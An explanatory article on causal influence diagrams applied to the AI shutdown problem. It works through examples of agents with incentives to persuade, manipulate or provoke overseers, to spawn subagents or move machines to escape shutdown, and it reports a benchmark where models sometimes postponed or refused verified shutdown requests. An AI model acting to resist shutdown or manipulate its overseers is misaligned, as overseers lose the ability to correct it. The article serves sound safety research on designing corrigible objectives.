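# Causal influence diagrams and an AI agent's incentive to influence its overseer's decision to intervene

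## An agent that can affect its own shutdown, drawn as a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choices, the reward its training maximises, and other relevant facts about the world, and its arrows represent causal influence. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to find which parts of its environment an agent has an incentive to influence. One such part is the agent's overseer, meaning the human or humans who can shut it down or correct it. An agent that can affect the overseer's decision to intervene may get more reward by doing so. The diagrams show when this is possible and which changes to the agent's objective would remove the incentive.

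*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses one example throughout, a highly competent future chatbot trained to maximise the time a human spends talking to it. Suppose each further minute earns one unit of reward and the conversation would otherwise run for another 30 minutes. If there is a one-in-five chance that the human will end it now, the chatbot expects 24 units instead of 30, and any action that halves that chance raises the expected reward by three units. This incentive to avoid shutdown requires neither an explicit instruction in the objective nor a fear of death.

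Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that for almost any goal, an overseer's standing power to override the agent lowers the goal's expected attainment, provided that the agent treats the goal as settled and gives no weight to the chance that an override corrects a mistake. Clark traces the idea to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, whose example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, "will resist being turned off". Gallow, however, finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires has no better than even odds of favouring its own survival. Clark replies that the argument does not depend on random desires, because if reaching a goal takes time, stopping the agent early lowers attainment by definition. That seems right for the chatbot and for any agent that collects its reward as it works, though it leaves the size of the loss largely open.

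An overseer can intervene without shutting a system down. Carey and Everitt start from any corrective instruction a human might give because of errors in a system's beliefs, objective or behaviour. A human might also override a single dangerous action, or retrain the system towards a different objective. By the standard of the old objective, retraining is about as bad as shutdown, since afterwards nothing may be left pursuing that objective. Carey and Everitt nonetheless consider only a single yes-or-no request to shut down. They argue that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction, and that a long interaction can be divided into moments at each of which the system could stop. Thornley's version of the problem has a shutdown button, and the agent must neither prevent anyone from pressing it nor cause anyone to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces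 the button with any request to shut down. It also drops the ban on causing a request, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In this literature, an agent has an incentive to influence its overseer when some available action would raise its expected reward by changing the overseer's decision. The agent may still not take that action. It may lack the ability, the action may lose more reward than it gains, or training may have produced a system that does not behave much like a reward maximiser. Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction."

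Tests of current models support this, as the models mostly stop when told to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model could check a signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. Qwen did worst, at 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Four of the seven failed to comply in at most 1.1% of cases on both the repairs and the command-line tasks.

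Some of the refusals do look as if the model made the same calculation as the chatbot. Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and still asked to postpone it, because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In the developers' conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had verified the request. But on the command-line tasks the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, and on the software repairs about half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues add that stated reasons do not establish an agent's motivation. A model can have a reason to resist and still comply, and it can keep working because it is confused about who is asking.

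### The path from the first action to the reward

A diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices. Utility nodes are what the agent maximises. Everything else is an ordinary variable, which takes its value from its causes and from chance. The chatbot needs five nodes, and they form a chain:

D1 → H → D2 → S → R

D1 is how the chatbot shapes the conversation before any request. H is the request from the overseer, who is the user. H=0 means the user asks the chatbot to shut down, and H=1 means the user lets it continue. D2 is what the chatbot does after the request, such as obeying or disobeying it. S is whether the chatbot has shut down, with S=0 meaning that it has. R is the chatbot's reward, which is its conversation time.

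- D1 → H: the course of the conversation affects whether the user asks to stop. Charm, guilt and plain usefulness all travel along this arrow, and the graph alone does not separate manipulation from good service.
- H → D2: the chatbot observes the request before it chooses. An arrow into a decision is an information link. It shows what the agent knows at that moment, and it does not force the choice.
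- D2 → S: the chatbot's choice affects whether it really stops.
- S → R: a chatbot that has stopped collects no more conversation time.

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point forwards, along which a change at the first node can reach the last. If no arrow joins two nodes, neither directly influences the other. Carey and Everitt call a model a shutdown problem if it has one agent, two decisions and a directed path from D1 through H, D2 and S to U, where U is how well things go for the human. Other variables may sit between these nodes. The agent's own reward R is also downstream of S, and the problem is worth studying because R differs from U.

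Influencing the overseer can benefit the agent only if a path leads from D1 through H to R, and the formal test for an incentive starts from this condition.

### Functions, policies and expected reward

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, distinguish the graph, which fixes only the structure of an interaction, from a model, which also fixes how the variables depend on one another. One such model, the structural causal influence model, gives every non-decision variable a structural function, a rule that computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a random input. The agent supplies the function for each decision node by adopting a policy, a rule that picks an action for each possible observation. An optimal policy maximises expected reward.

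Carey and Everitt use a minimal set of functions for the chatbot. A hidden variable L records whether the user values the conversation (L=1) or would rather be without it (L=0), with equal probability. The chatbot either manipulates the user (D1=1) or does not (D1=0). The user's request is H = D1 ⊕ L, where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, so users ask for what they want unless they are manipulated, in which case they ask for the opposite. The second decision determines shutdown, S = D2. The human's utility is U = S(2L−1), which is +1 if a welcome conversation continues, −1 if an unwelcome one continues, and 0 after a shutdown.

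Their figure has no node for the chatbot's reward. The simplest choice that fits the description is R = S, so the chatbot gets one unit of reward if the conversation continues and none if it stops. Four policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | User values the chat | User does not | Expected U | Expected R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone and obey | continues | stops | ½ | ½ |
| Manipulate and obey | stops | continues | −½ | ½ |
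| Manipulate and do the opposite of what the user asks | continues | stops | ½ | ½ |
| Continue whatever the user asks | continues | continues | 0 | 1 |

The chatbot's best policy is the last one, which ignores the request and so needs no manipulation. Even if the chatbot had to obey, scrambling requests would gain it nothing on average, because it cannot tell in advance which users want to leave.

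A small change to one function alters this. In a second model, from an appendix by Carey and Everitt, manipulation only makes some people who would prefer a shutdown fail to ask for it. If half of them fail to ask, an obedient chatbot that manipulates its users continues three-quarters of the time instead of half, which raises its expected reward from ½ to ¾. The path through H is the same in both models, but an obedient chatbot has a reason to manipulate only in the second. A graph can therefore show that an incentive is possible or impossible, but not that it is present. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that the graphical tests don't measure an incentive's strength, which depends on how strong the causal relationships are.

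### Interventions and counterfactuals

"Intervention" also has a technical sense, separate from anything an overseer does. The intervention do(H=0) sets the request to "shut down" from outside. In the model, it replaces the function for H with the constant 0 and leaves every other function unchanged.

Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the chatbot does not manipulate. If it observes H=0, it can infer that the user dislikes the conversation, since only such users ask to stop. Under do(H=0), each value of L keeps probability one half, because the request no longer comes from the user's wishes. Biyani and colleagues do something close to this with real models by cutting a recorded session at a chosen point and inserting a stop request, whatever the agent had done up to then. The recording need not come from the model under test. Their experiment therefore measures D2, the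 response to a request. The model has no chance to use D1 to prevent the request, so low rates of non-compliance are no evidence about whether it would.

A counterfactual is about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. Suppose the chatbot did not manipulate a user (D1=0) and the user asked it to stop (H=0). To work out whether the same user would have asked it to stop if manipulated, we first infer from these values that L=0. We then keep L=0, set D1=1 from outside and run the functions again. The result is H = 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, so this user would have let the chatbot continue.

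In a nested counterfactual, one variable takes the value it would have had under a different action, while the actual action stays the same. This lets the formal test isolate the reward that an action produces through one variable. For the same user and a chatbot that always obeys, we set H to 1, the value it would have had under manipulation, but leave D1 at 0. The chatbot now continues and its reward rises from 0 to 1, entirely because the request changed. For a user who enjoys the conversation, the same change to H lowers the reward from 1 to 0, which is why the two effects cancel in the table.

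Experiments may not be able to determine these functions. In a rival model of the chatbot, manipulation has no effect, so H = L always. An experimenter who can set D1 and record H, but cannot see L, will find that users ask to stop half the time in both models, with or without manipulation, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Yet the models disagree about individual users, since every user in the original model would have made the opposite request under the other treatment, while no user in the rival model would have. Carey makes the same point with a lawn sprinkler, and notes that statisticians have criticised quantities that compare two incompatible versions of events because they rest on assumptions that no experiment could check. This problem does not arise for a toy chatbot, whose functions are stipulated, but anyone modelling a real chatbot has to defend the functions they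 choose.

### Why obeying and shutting down are separate nodes

In the chatbot's functions, S is a copy of D2. Carey and Everitt keep both variables because in other cases the two can differ in either direction.

An agent may choose to obey a shutdown request and still fail to shut down, if it earlier created subagents (other programs that carry on its work) that have no way of receiving the request. S includes the subagents, so S=0 only if they have stopped too. The graph shows this possibility as an extra arrow from D1 to S, because the agent's earlier decision can limit the effect of obeying later. Similarly, the chatbot can close the conversation on request and open a new chat window.

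If the human instead shuts the system down by pulling the plug, the graph has an arrow from H to S, because the request takes effect directly, whatever the agent chooses at D2. The agent then gains nothing by disobeying, so it can influence its shutdown only through D1, before the human acts.

The earlier off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is narrower in other ways. It assumes a human who is rational or nearly so, while Carey and Everitt allow the human to behave in any way and the agent to have any set of actions at both stages. They also treat H as an ordinary variable, so the human is part of the agent's environment and not a second player with a strategy.

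S is harder to define for a real system than for a diagram. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has delegated its work may achieve little. Carey and Everitt say the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand back control, and they note that defining shutdown has received limited attention.

### From decision analysis to agents' incentives

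Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had collected. A conventional decision tree, with a branch for every sequence of events, would have been too large. The new diagrams needed fewer probability estimates and also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. They were only partly causal, because they showed what would follow from a decision but generally not what would happen if something else in the diagram were changed from outside.

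The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal models that distinguish questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid combined these models with influence diagrams in what are now called structural causal influence models. Separate work, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces to Koller and Milch, extended influence diagrams to several agents.

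The step that matters for shutdown came in 2019, when Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used the diagrams to ask what an agent would gain by observing or controlling a variable. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) write that "we invert the perspective". The diagrams had been used to advise a decision-maker, and the researchers now used them to predict what training on a given objective would lead a machine-learning system to do. Carey suggests that the method suits such systems better than it suits people because their training objectives are written down exactly. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which formed around this research, has since applied the diagrams to unfair predictions, deception and agents that tamper with their own reward.

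Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that they renamed "control incentives" as "instrumental control incentives". The longer name distinguishes control that an agent exerts as a means to its reward from control that arises as a side effect.

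## How the diagram reveals an incentive to control the overseer's decision

An action can affect an agent's reward by using up time, advancing the task, and changing what the overseer decides. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's request if its choice of action changes its expected reward through that request. The nested counterfactual separates this effect from the action's other effects.

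### Persuading the overseer

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if its task runs and 0 if the overseer shuts it down. The agent always obeys a shutdown request, so its only real choice, D, comes beforehand. It can leave the overseer alone (D=0) or try to persuade the overseer to let it continue (D=1). Persuasion reduces the reward by 1, perhaps because it takes time. The overseer requests shutdown with probability 0.4 if left alone and 0.1 if the agent uses persuasion.

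The graph is D → H → R, with another arrow from D to R because persuasion reduces the reward. The agent's later choice and shutdown don't need separate nodes, because an obedient agent stops exactly when the overseer asks. The reward is R = 10H − D.

Leaving the overseer alone yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. Persuading yields 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the agent does best by persuading. The difference of 2 combines the 1 lost by persuading with the effect of persuasion on the request. To isolate that effect, suppose the agent persuades and still loses 1, but the overseer decides as they would have if left alone. The agent then expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. The agent therefore gains 8 − 5 = 3 by influencing the overseer's decision.

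Sorting the possible overseers by how they would respond shows where the gap comes from.

| Overseer | Probability | R if left alone | R if persuaded | R if persuaded, with H as if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests shutdown either way | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Requests shutdown unless persuaded | 0.3 | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| Never requests shutdown | 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Expected reward | | 6 | 8 | 5 |

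Only the overseers in the second row change their decision, and they account for the whole gap (0.3 × 10 = 3). The gap does not depend on this sorting. Some overseers might react against persuasion, for example, and request a shutdown they would not otherwise have wanted. As long as the two shutdown probabilities stay at 0.4 and 0.1, the three expected rewards stay the same, because the reward depends only on the request and the cost. An experimenter could therefore find the gap without any assumption about individual overseers, by measuring how often overseers request shutdown with and without persuasion.

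### The definition

Everitt and colleagues give the formal definition in *Agent Incentives*, for models with a single decision. Write H_d for the request that the overseer would make if the agent took action d. Write R(H_d) for the reward if the request took that value while the agent's actual action stayed as it was. Let o be whatever the agent observes before it acts. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on H, given o, if under every optimal policy

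E[R(H_d) | o] ≠ E[R | o].

The 2021 text does not specify the action d. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, requires only that the two sides differ for some alternative action. In the persuasion example, the agent observes nothing, the only optimal policy is to persuade, and d is leaving the overseer alone. The left side is 5 and the right side 8. Statisticians who study how causes work through intermediate variables call this difference a natural indirect effect.

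The condition covers every optimal policy because an agent may have several. If one of them earned its reward in a way that did not involve the overseer's decision, the agent would not need to influence that decision, so under the definition it would have no incentive to do so.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same idea in *Incentives from a causal perspective* using two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through H, and the other affects it in every other way. An incentive on H exists if changing the copy that acts through H changes the reward. When both copies are set to "persuade", the agent expects a reward of 8. Switching only the copy that acts through H to "leave alone" lowers the expected reward to 5. Setting only that copy to "persuade" would give 9, because the agent would get persuasion's effect on the overseer without the reward it loses by persuading.

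An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on H without acting on it. Suppose persuasion reduces the reward by 4 instead of 1. Persuading the overseer now yields 5 and leaving the overseer alone still yields 6, so the best policy is to leave the overseer alone. But if the request alone changed to what persuasion would have produced, the reward would rise from 6 to 9. The two sides of the definition still differ, so the incentive remains. The agent does not act on it because the changed request would add only 3 to the reward, while persuasion would subtract 4. The definition tests whether influencing the overseer would benefit the agent, but whether the agent should do so also depends on the action's other effects.

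### The test on the graph

Someone analysing a real system will seldom know the probabilities but may still know which things influence which. For that case, Everitt and colleagues prove a test that uses only the arrows. A graph with one decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on H exactly when it contains a directed path from D through H to the reward.

Saying that the graph "admits" the incentive means only that at least one choice of functions and probabilities for the graph produces it, while other choices may not.

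The first half of the proof covers graphs with no directed path from D to R through H. In such a graph, either D has no directed path to H or H has none to R. If D cannot reach H, the overseer's request is the same whatever the agent does, so replacing H with the request that would have followed another action leaves it unchanged. If H cannot reach R, the request may change but the reward does not. In both cases R(H_d) equals R for every setting of the chance inputs, so the two expectations are equal under any policy, including the optimal ones, and the agent has no incentive to control the request, whatever the probabilities and rewards.

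For the other half, suppose the path exists. It is then enough to find one set of functions that produces the incentive. Let the agent's decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The reward then equals the agent's decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a reward of 1. If H instead took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the reward would be 0. Because this changes the reward, the agent has an incentive to control H in this model.

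Logicians call the half about missing paths soundness and the half about existing paths completeness. Completeness means that no test using only the arrows can rule out the incentive in more graphs, since any test that ruled it out in a graph with such a path would be wrong about at least one model.

The path can be present without the incentive. If persuasion does not work, so that the overseer requests shutdown with probability 0.4 either way, the gap is zero. The gap is also zero if a shut-down agent still collects its 10, and it was zero for the obedient chatbot that scrambled every user's request. So if the graph is right, a missing path guarantees that there is no incentive, but a path shows only that there could be one. Carey notes that researchers have not yet established how often the incentive is present when the graph allows it. He suggests that it might nearly always be, by analogy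 with a known result that variables are almost always statistically dependent when a graph allows them to be. That would make a path stronger evidence of an incentive, though the incentive could still be tiny.

The test applies whatever H stands for. Everitt and colleagues apply it to a content recommender that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the recommender can have an incentive to influence those opinions. It might, for example, stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect the clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts, so the recommender cannot have an incentive to control them.

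Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out that the incentive in this example depends on two links, one from the posts to the opinions and one from the opinions to the objective. Designers can do little about the first, but they can change the objective. Much the same is true when an agent has an overseer. If designers cut the link from the agent's behaviour to the overseer's decision, the overseer would decide without regard to what the agent does, which would defeat the purpose of having one, so the link they can change is the one from the request to the reward.

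Carey and colleagues also warn that removing an agent's incentive to control one variable achieves little if the agent still has an incentive to control a proxy, a second variable that moves with the first. Suppose an agent's reward no longer depends on the shutdown request but does depend on how satisfied the overseer says they are. The graph then has no path through H, yet the agent may flatter the overseer just as much as before, which may make the overseer slower to request a shutdown.

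### Control the agent would value but does not have

The value of control is an older concept from decision analysis. A variable has positive value of control if the agent would expect more reward if it could choose how that variable behaves, whether or not it actually can. In the persuasion example, an agent that could set H itself would set it to 1, skip the persuasion and get a reward of 10. Without that power, the most it can get is 8, so the value of control over H is 2.

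Now suppose that nothing the agent does can affect the overseer. The agent's best result falls to 6, and the value of control over H rises to 4. The instrumental control incentive disappears, because the graph no longer has an arrow from D to H. This agent would gain more from controlling the request than the persuasive agent would, but it has no means of doing so. Everitt, Fox and colleagues make the same point with the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would like to control the weather, but his sprinkler does not affect it.

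The graphical test for value of control does not depend on whether the agent can influence H. The analyst first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help the agent choose, then checks for a directed path from H to the reward. The deletion matters because a path from H to the reward may run through the agent's own decision, and that path gives H no value if the agent has no use for knowing H.

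The first version of the incentive concept, the 2019 "intervention incentive", was in effect value of control. Carey and colleagues objected that it counted outcomes the agent could not bring about. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if no move would cause this. In 2020 they replaced it with the "control incentive", now called the instrumental control incentive, which requires a path from the agent's decision to the variable. In the early papers, an "intervention incentive" on an overseer's decision may therefore mean only that the agent would benefit from controlling it, whether or not it can.

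### Reacting to the request

The third concept, the response incentive, concerns influence in the opposite direction, from the overseer's request to the agent's decision. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, choose differently when that variable changed. The change comes from outside after the agent has fixed its policy, so the agent cannot adapt the policy to it.

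H can have a response incentive only through the agent's later choice, D2, which the agent makes after H happens. The agent must also have a use for the information. Suppose that at D2 the agent can keep running whatever the overseer asks, and that running gives a reward of 10 with or without permission. Once the agent has chosen whether to run, knowing the request doesn't help it predict the reward that this choice can affect, so the analyst deletes the arrow from H to D2. The test for a response incentive is whether the remaining graph has a directed path from the variable to the decision. There is no such path here, so H has no response incentive and the agent's best policy is to ignore the overseer.

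A designer might respond by subtracting 20 from the agent's reward if it keeps running after a shutdown request. The reward now depends directly on both H and the agent's action. An agent that receives a request gets 0 for stopping and 10 − 20 = −10 for continuing to run, so it stops. Without a request, it runs. Every optimal policy at D2 now responds to H, as the designer intended.

The fine also changes the agent's reasons at the earlier decision, D1. Before the fine, the agent was going to run in any case, so persuasion was wasted effort, and it expected 10 if it left the overseer alone and 9 if it persuaded. After the fine it obeys, so it expects 6 if it leaves the overseer alone and 8 if it persuades. The penalty that makes the agent respect the overseer's decision also gives it a reason to influence that decision. A good design would keep the agent's response to H at D2 and remove its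 incentive to control H at D1. The definitions allow this, but a penalty for disobedience is not enough to achieve it.

| Concept | Question about H | Path the graph needs | Persuasion example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of control | Would the agent gain by setting H itself? | From H to the reward, after deleting useless observations | Yes: 10 instead of 8 |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy react to H? | From H to the decision, after deleting useless observations | Yes at D2, if the agent is fined for ignoring H |
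| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's action change its expected reward by way of H? | From the decision through H to the reward | Yes at D1: 8 against 5 |

Everitt and colleagues mention a shutdown button as a case where a response incentive is desirable, but in other settings it is a problem. If a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades, a response incentive on race means that every optimal version of the model would predict differently for some applicant if that applicant's race were different. Even for shutdown, a response incentive only means that the agent's choice depends on the request, not that the choice is the right one. An agent that responded to each shutdown request by copying itself to another machine would satisfy the definition. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues treat this as a limitation of graphical analysis, which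 can only distinguish agents with some incentive to respond from agents with none.

### Problems with two decisions

The definitions cover only one decision, but a shutdown problem has two, D1 and D2. The persuasion example avoided this problem by assuming that the agent always obeys. In general, the analyst can fix the agent's policy at D2, treat D2 as an ordinary variable that follows that policy, and then analyze the incentives at D1.

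The agent has an instrumental control incentive on H at D1, worth 3, if its policy is to obey, but none if it will run regardless, like the chatbot that ignored every request. Training an agent to obey, without changing anything else, can therefore give it a reason to manipulate its overseer.

In problems with several decisions, Carey classifies incentives by what the agent does at its other decisions. An incentive may be present whatever policy the agent follows there, only when that policy is optimal, or only under some particular policy that may be far from optimal. In his example, a lock opens with the digits 9 and 9. An agent that has entered the first 9 has an incentive to control the second digit, but an agent that entered 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut whatever it does next.

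In the shutdown example without a fine, no optimal policy produces an incentive at D1, because the optimal policy ignores the request. The incentive appears only if the agent follows the obedient policy, so someone who looked only at optimal policies would miss it. But designers hope for the obedient policy, and an agent might acquire it through separate training or because the overseer can cut the power.

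The graphical test is still usable. Carey proves that if the analyst turns every other decision into a chance variable and the test then finds no path, no policy at those decisions can create the incentive. In the chain D1 → H → D2 → S → R, the test does find a path, so the incentive can't be ruled out without checking the numbers.

Alternatively, the analyst can combine both decisions into a single policy choice at the start. Everitt and colleagues note that the analysis then no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. This matters for shutdown, because the designer wants the agent to respond at D2 and to leave the overseer alone at D1.

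Fixing the later policy also has a drawback. Instrumental control incentives and value of control both involve hypothetical changes to the agent's situation, and it is not obvious why the agent's other decisions would stay the same after such a change, since policies adapt in practice. The analysis is most convincing when something outside the agent's control fixes D2, as when the overseer can cut the power.

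### Sets of variables, and intent

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a revised version of the 2021 paper, is a chapter of Carey's thesis. It keeps the inequality that defines an instrumental control incentive but applies it to sets of variables as well as single ones. A graph passes the test if a path runs through at least one member of the set. The revision also extends response incentives to sets of variables and moves value of control to an appendix.

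The change matters when an agent has more than one overseer. Suppose an agent has two overseers and shuts down only if both ask it to. If it leaves them alone, both will ask, and it earns 0. If it persuades them not to ask, which reduces its reward by 1, it keeps running and earns a net reward of 9. If only the first overseer's decision is then reset to what it would have been without persuasion, the second still wants the agent to continue, so it still earns 9. The same holds if only the second overseer's decision is reset. By the 2021 definition, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on either decision, even though its whole reward comes from persuading the overseers. Resetting both decisions together lowers the reward to −1, so under the revised definition the agent has an incentive on the pair. Analysts who check overseers one at a time could miss this incentive, although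 the graph would still show that it is possible, because the graph has a path through each overseer.

The revision also connects incentives with intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and later Ward and colleagues, had defined an agent's intent to influence a variable by asking whether a worse policy would have done as well if the effect on that variable were guaranteed. In the persuasion example, leaving the overseer alone would yield 9 if the overseer were sure to decide as they would after persuasion. This is more than the 8 from persuading, so the agent persuaded in order to change the request. Carey also asks the reverse, whether the best policy would do as badly as the alternative if it lost its effect on the variable. Persuasion without its effect on the request yields 5, less than the 6 from leaving the overseer alone, so the agent has intent by this test too.

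An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable without intending to influence it. Suppose the conversation with the overseer adds 2 to the agent's reward, because it clarifies the task, instead of subtracting 1. Talking now yields 9 + 2 = 11. With the request held as it would have been without the conversation, talking yields 6 + 2 = 8. The difference is still 3, so the agent still has an instrumental control incentive on H. But 8 is more than the 6 it would get by saying nothing, so the agent would talk to the overseer even if this had no effect on the request, and by both tests it does not intend to influence the request. Intent also depends on the agent's beliefs, whereas the incentive depends on how the world actually works. Even so, all of these concepts share one graphical test, which is whether the diagram has a directed path from the decision through the variable to the reward.

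None of them covers a variable that the agent changes only as a side effect. The revised paper introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, for such variables.

### Why the arrows have to be causal

Two graphs can fit the same data perfectly but imply different incentives for the agent. Everitt and colleagues show this with pairs of diagrams, and a simplified version of the shutdown problem shows it too. Suppose persuasion always works and doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and an overseer left alone always requests shutdown. The agent then keeps running if it persuades the overseer and stops if it doesn't. In one graph, the agent's decision D affects the overseer's decision H, and H affects the reward R because the overseer's decision determines whether the agent earns it. In another, D affects both H and R, and there is no arrow from H to R, so the overseer's decision makes no difference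 to the reward.

Both graphs predict the same records for every policy the agent might follow. When the agent persuades the overseer, the overseer lets it continue and it earns 10; otherwise it earns nothing. Only the first graph admits an instrumental control incentive on H, the overseer's decision. Finding out which graph is right requires setting H independently of the agent's action. If a shutdown request after successful persuasion reduces the reward to 0, the arrow from H to R belongs in the graph.

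Both graphs are acceptable under the looser rule for older influence diagrams, whose arrows were only partly causal. A similar problem affects response incentives. If an overseer's worry causes the shutdown request, a graph in which the request causes the worry can match the same statistics, but in that graph an obedient agent would appear not to respond to the worry. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and colleagues that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

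### What the graph leaves out

The method is most useful to someone who knows which variables influence which but not by how much. Carey points out that an analyst who knows too little about the causal structure cannot draw the graph, while one who has abundant experimental data may not need it because they can measure the worrying behaviour directly. Everitt and colleagues think unknown structure is a less serious problem for AI systems than elsewhere, because many of the causal relationships follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. That seems more plausible for the arrow from shutdown to the reward than for the arrow from the agent's behaviour to a person's decision.

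The graph does not show how strong an influence is, so the persuasion graph is the same whether persuasion lowers the chance of shutdown from 0.4 to 0.1 or only from 0.4 to 0.39. The gap is 3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so an agent that loses 1 unit of utility by persuading would do so only in the first. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs the full model, with its functions and probabilities. Fox and colleagues have released PyCID, an open-source Python library for working with causal influence diagrams, but the analyst still has to supply the numbers.

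Causal relationships that change are harder to represent, because a diagram has one fixed set of arrows and an agent may be able to alter which arrows exist. For example, an agent might be able to move to a machine that the overseer cannot switch off. If the agent moved, the overseer's request would no longer determine whether it stops. A single graph has to include the arrow from the request to shutdown in both cases, so only the functions show that the arrow sometimes has no effect. Carey suggests that a tree with a branch for each course of events would describe such situations better, and that researchers might devise graphical tests for trees.

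The persuasion example also treats the overseer as a fixed mechanism that responds to persuasion with a certain probability, but overseers adapt. An overseer who learned that the agent persuades whenever it can might discount what it says or request shutdown sooner. The agent's general policy would then affect the shutdown request even when the agent said nothing, and no arrow from a particular action would show this. Carey warns that adding a second strategic player might create incentives that the single-agent test had ruled out.

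## Making shutdown worth as much to the agent as continuing

In the persuasion example, the agent gains by influencing its overseer because it loses 10 units of reward if it is shut down. In *Corrigibility*, an early paper on AI systems that cooperate with correction, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue against addressing this with a penalty for manipulation. As long as the agent still loses reward when it is shut down, a penalty only gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the designers' definition of manipulation misses. They think it unwise to run such a search at all, even if the designers expect it to fail. They would rather change the reward for being shut down so that the agent has no reason to search.

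### A fixed payment

The simplest change is to give the agent a fixed reward whenever it shuts down on request. Adding a third option shows why the size of this reward matters. Besides leaving the overseer alone or persuading them, the agent can now provoke them, which also reduces its reward by 1 and raises the probability of a shutdown request to 0.9. Its expected reward then depends on the shutdown reward as follows.

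| Payment on shutdown | Leave alone | Persuade | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

With no payment the agent does best by persuading, and with a payment of 15 it does best by provoking. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an action that otherwise leaves the agent worse off becomes worthwhile if it makes a shutdown request less likely and the payment is low enough, or if it makes a request more likely and the payment is high enough. They think too high a payment could be very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own off switch might deliberately cause harm to get somebody to press it.

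In this example, any payment between 6⅔ and 12 stops the agent from interfering, but only because it loses a whole unit by doing so. As that loss shrinks, the range narrows toward 10, the amount the agent gets by continuing. The right payment also changes with the agent's prospects. If the payment matches those prospects at the start and the agent then wins the lottery, it would lose more from a shutdown than the payment covers. After a setback, it would rather be shut down and receive the payment.

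### Compensation that follows the agent's prospects

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed a payment that adjusts to the agent's prospects, an idea that researchers call utility indifference. Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, worked out a version for an agent that acts, sees whether the overseer has requested a shutdown, and acts again. These steps are D1, H and D2 in the shutdown diagram. The design has three parts:

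- R_normal is the reward for the agent's task.
- R_shutdown is a reward for shutting down properly.
- f(D1) is the compensation, which depends on the agent's first action and on nothing it does later.

If the overseer lets the agent continue (H=1), the agent gets R_normal. If the overseer requests a shutdown (H=0), it gets R_shutdown + f(D1), where

f(D1) = E[R_normal | H=1; D1] − E[R_shutdown | H=0; D1].

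The first term is the task reward the agent can expect after D1 when the overseer lets it continue. Giving the agent this amount on shutdown removes its reason to prevent a request. The second term subtracts what the agent expects to receive from the shutdown reward itself, which removes its reason to cause a request.

Once the overseer has asked for a shutdown, the compensation is a constant at D2, because D1 is in the past. Adding a constant does not change which action scores best, so the agent maximises R_shutdown and shuts down. The definition of f is also not circular, because the agent's choice at D2 does not depend on f, even though f depends on that choice.

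At D1, the agent expects E[R_normal | H=1; D1] if no request comes. If a request does come, it expects E[R_shutdown | H=0; D1] + f(D1), and substituting the formula for f gives E[R_normal | H=1; D1] again. The two cases are worth the same, so the probability of a request drops out:

E[R; D1] = E[R_normal | H=1; D1].

The agent therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that no shutdown request would come.

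Carey and Everitt write the design as an algorithm. For each possible policy at D1, it finds the best policy at D2 without compensation and uses that to compute f. It then picks the pair of policies with the highest compensated reward. The last line of the printed algorithm has the normal reward where the derivation requires the shutdown reward. In an interaction with many steps, f must include a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

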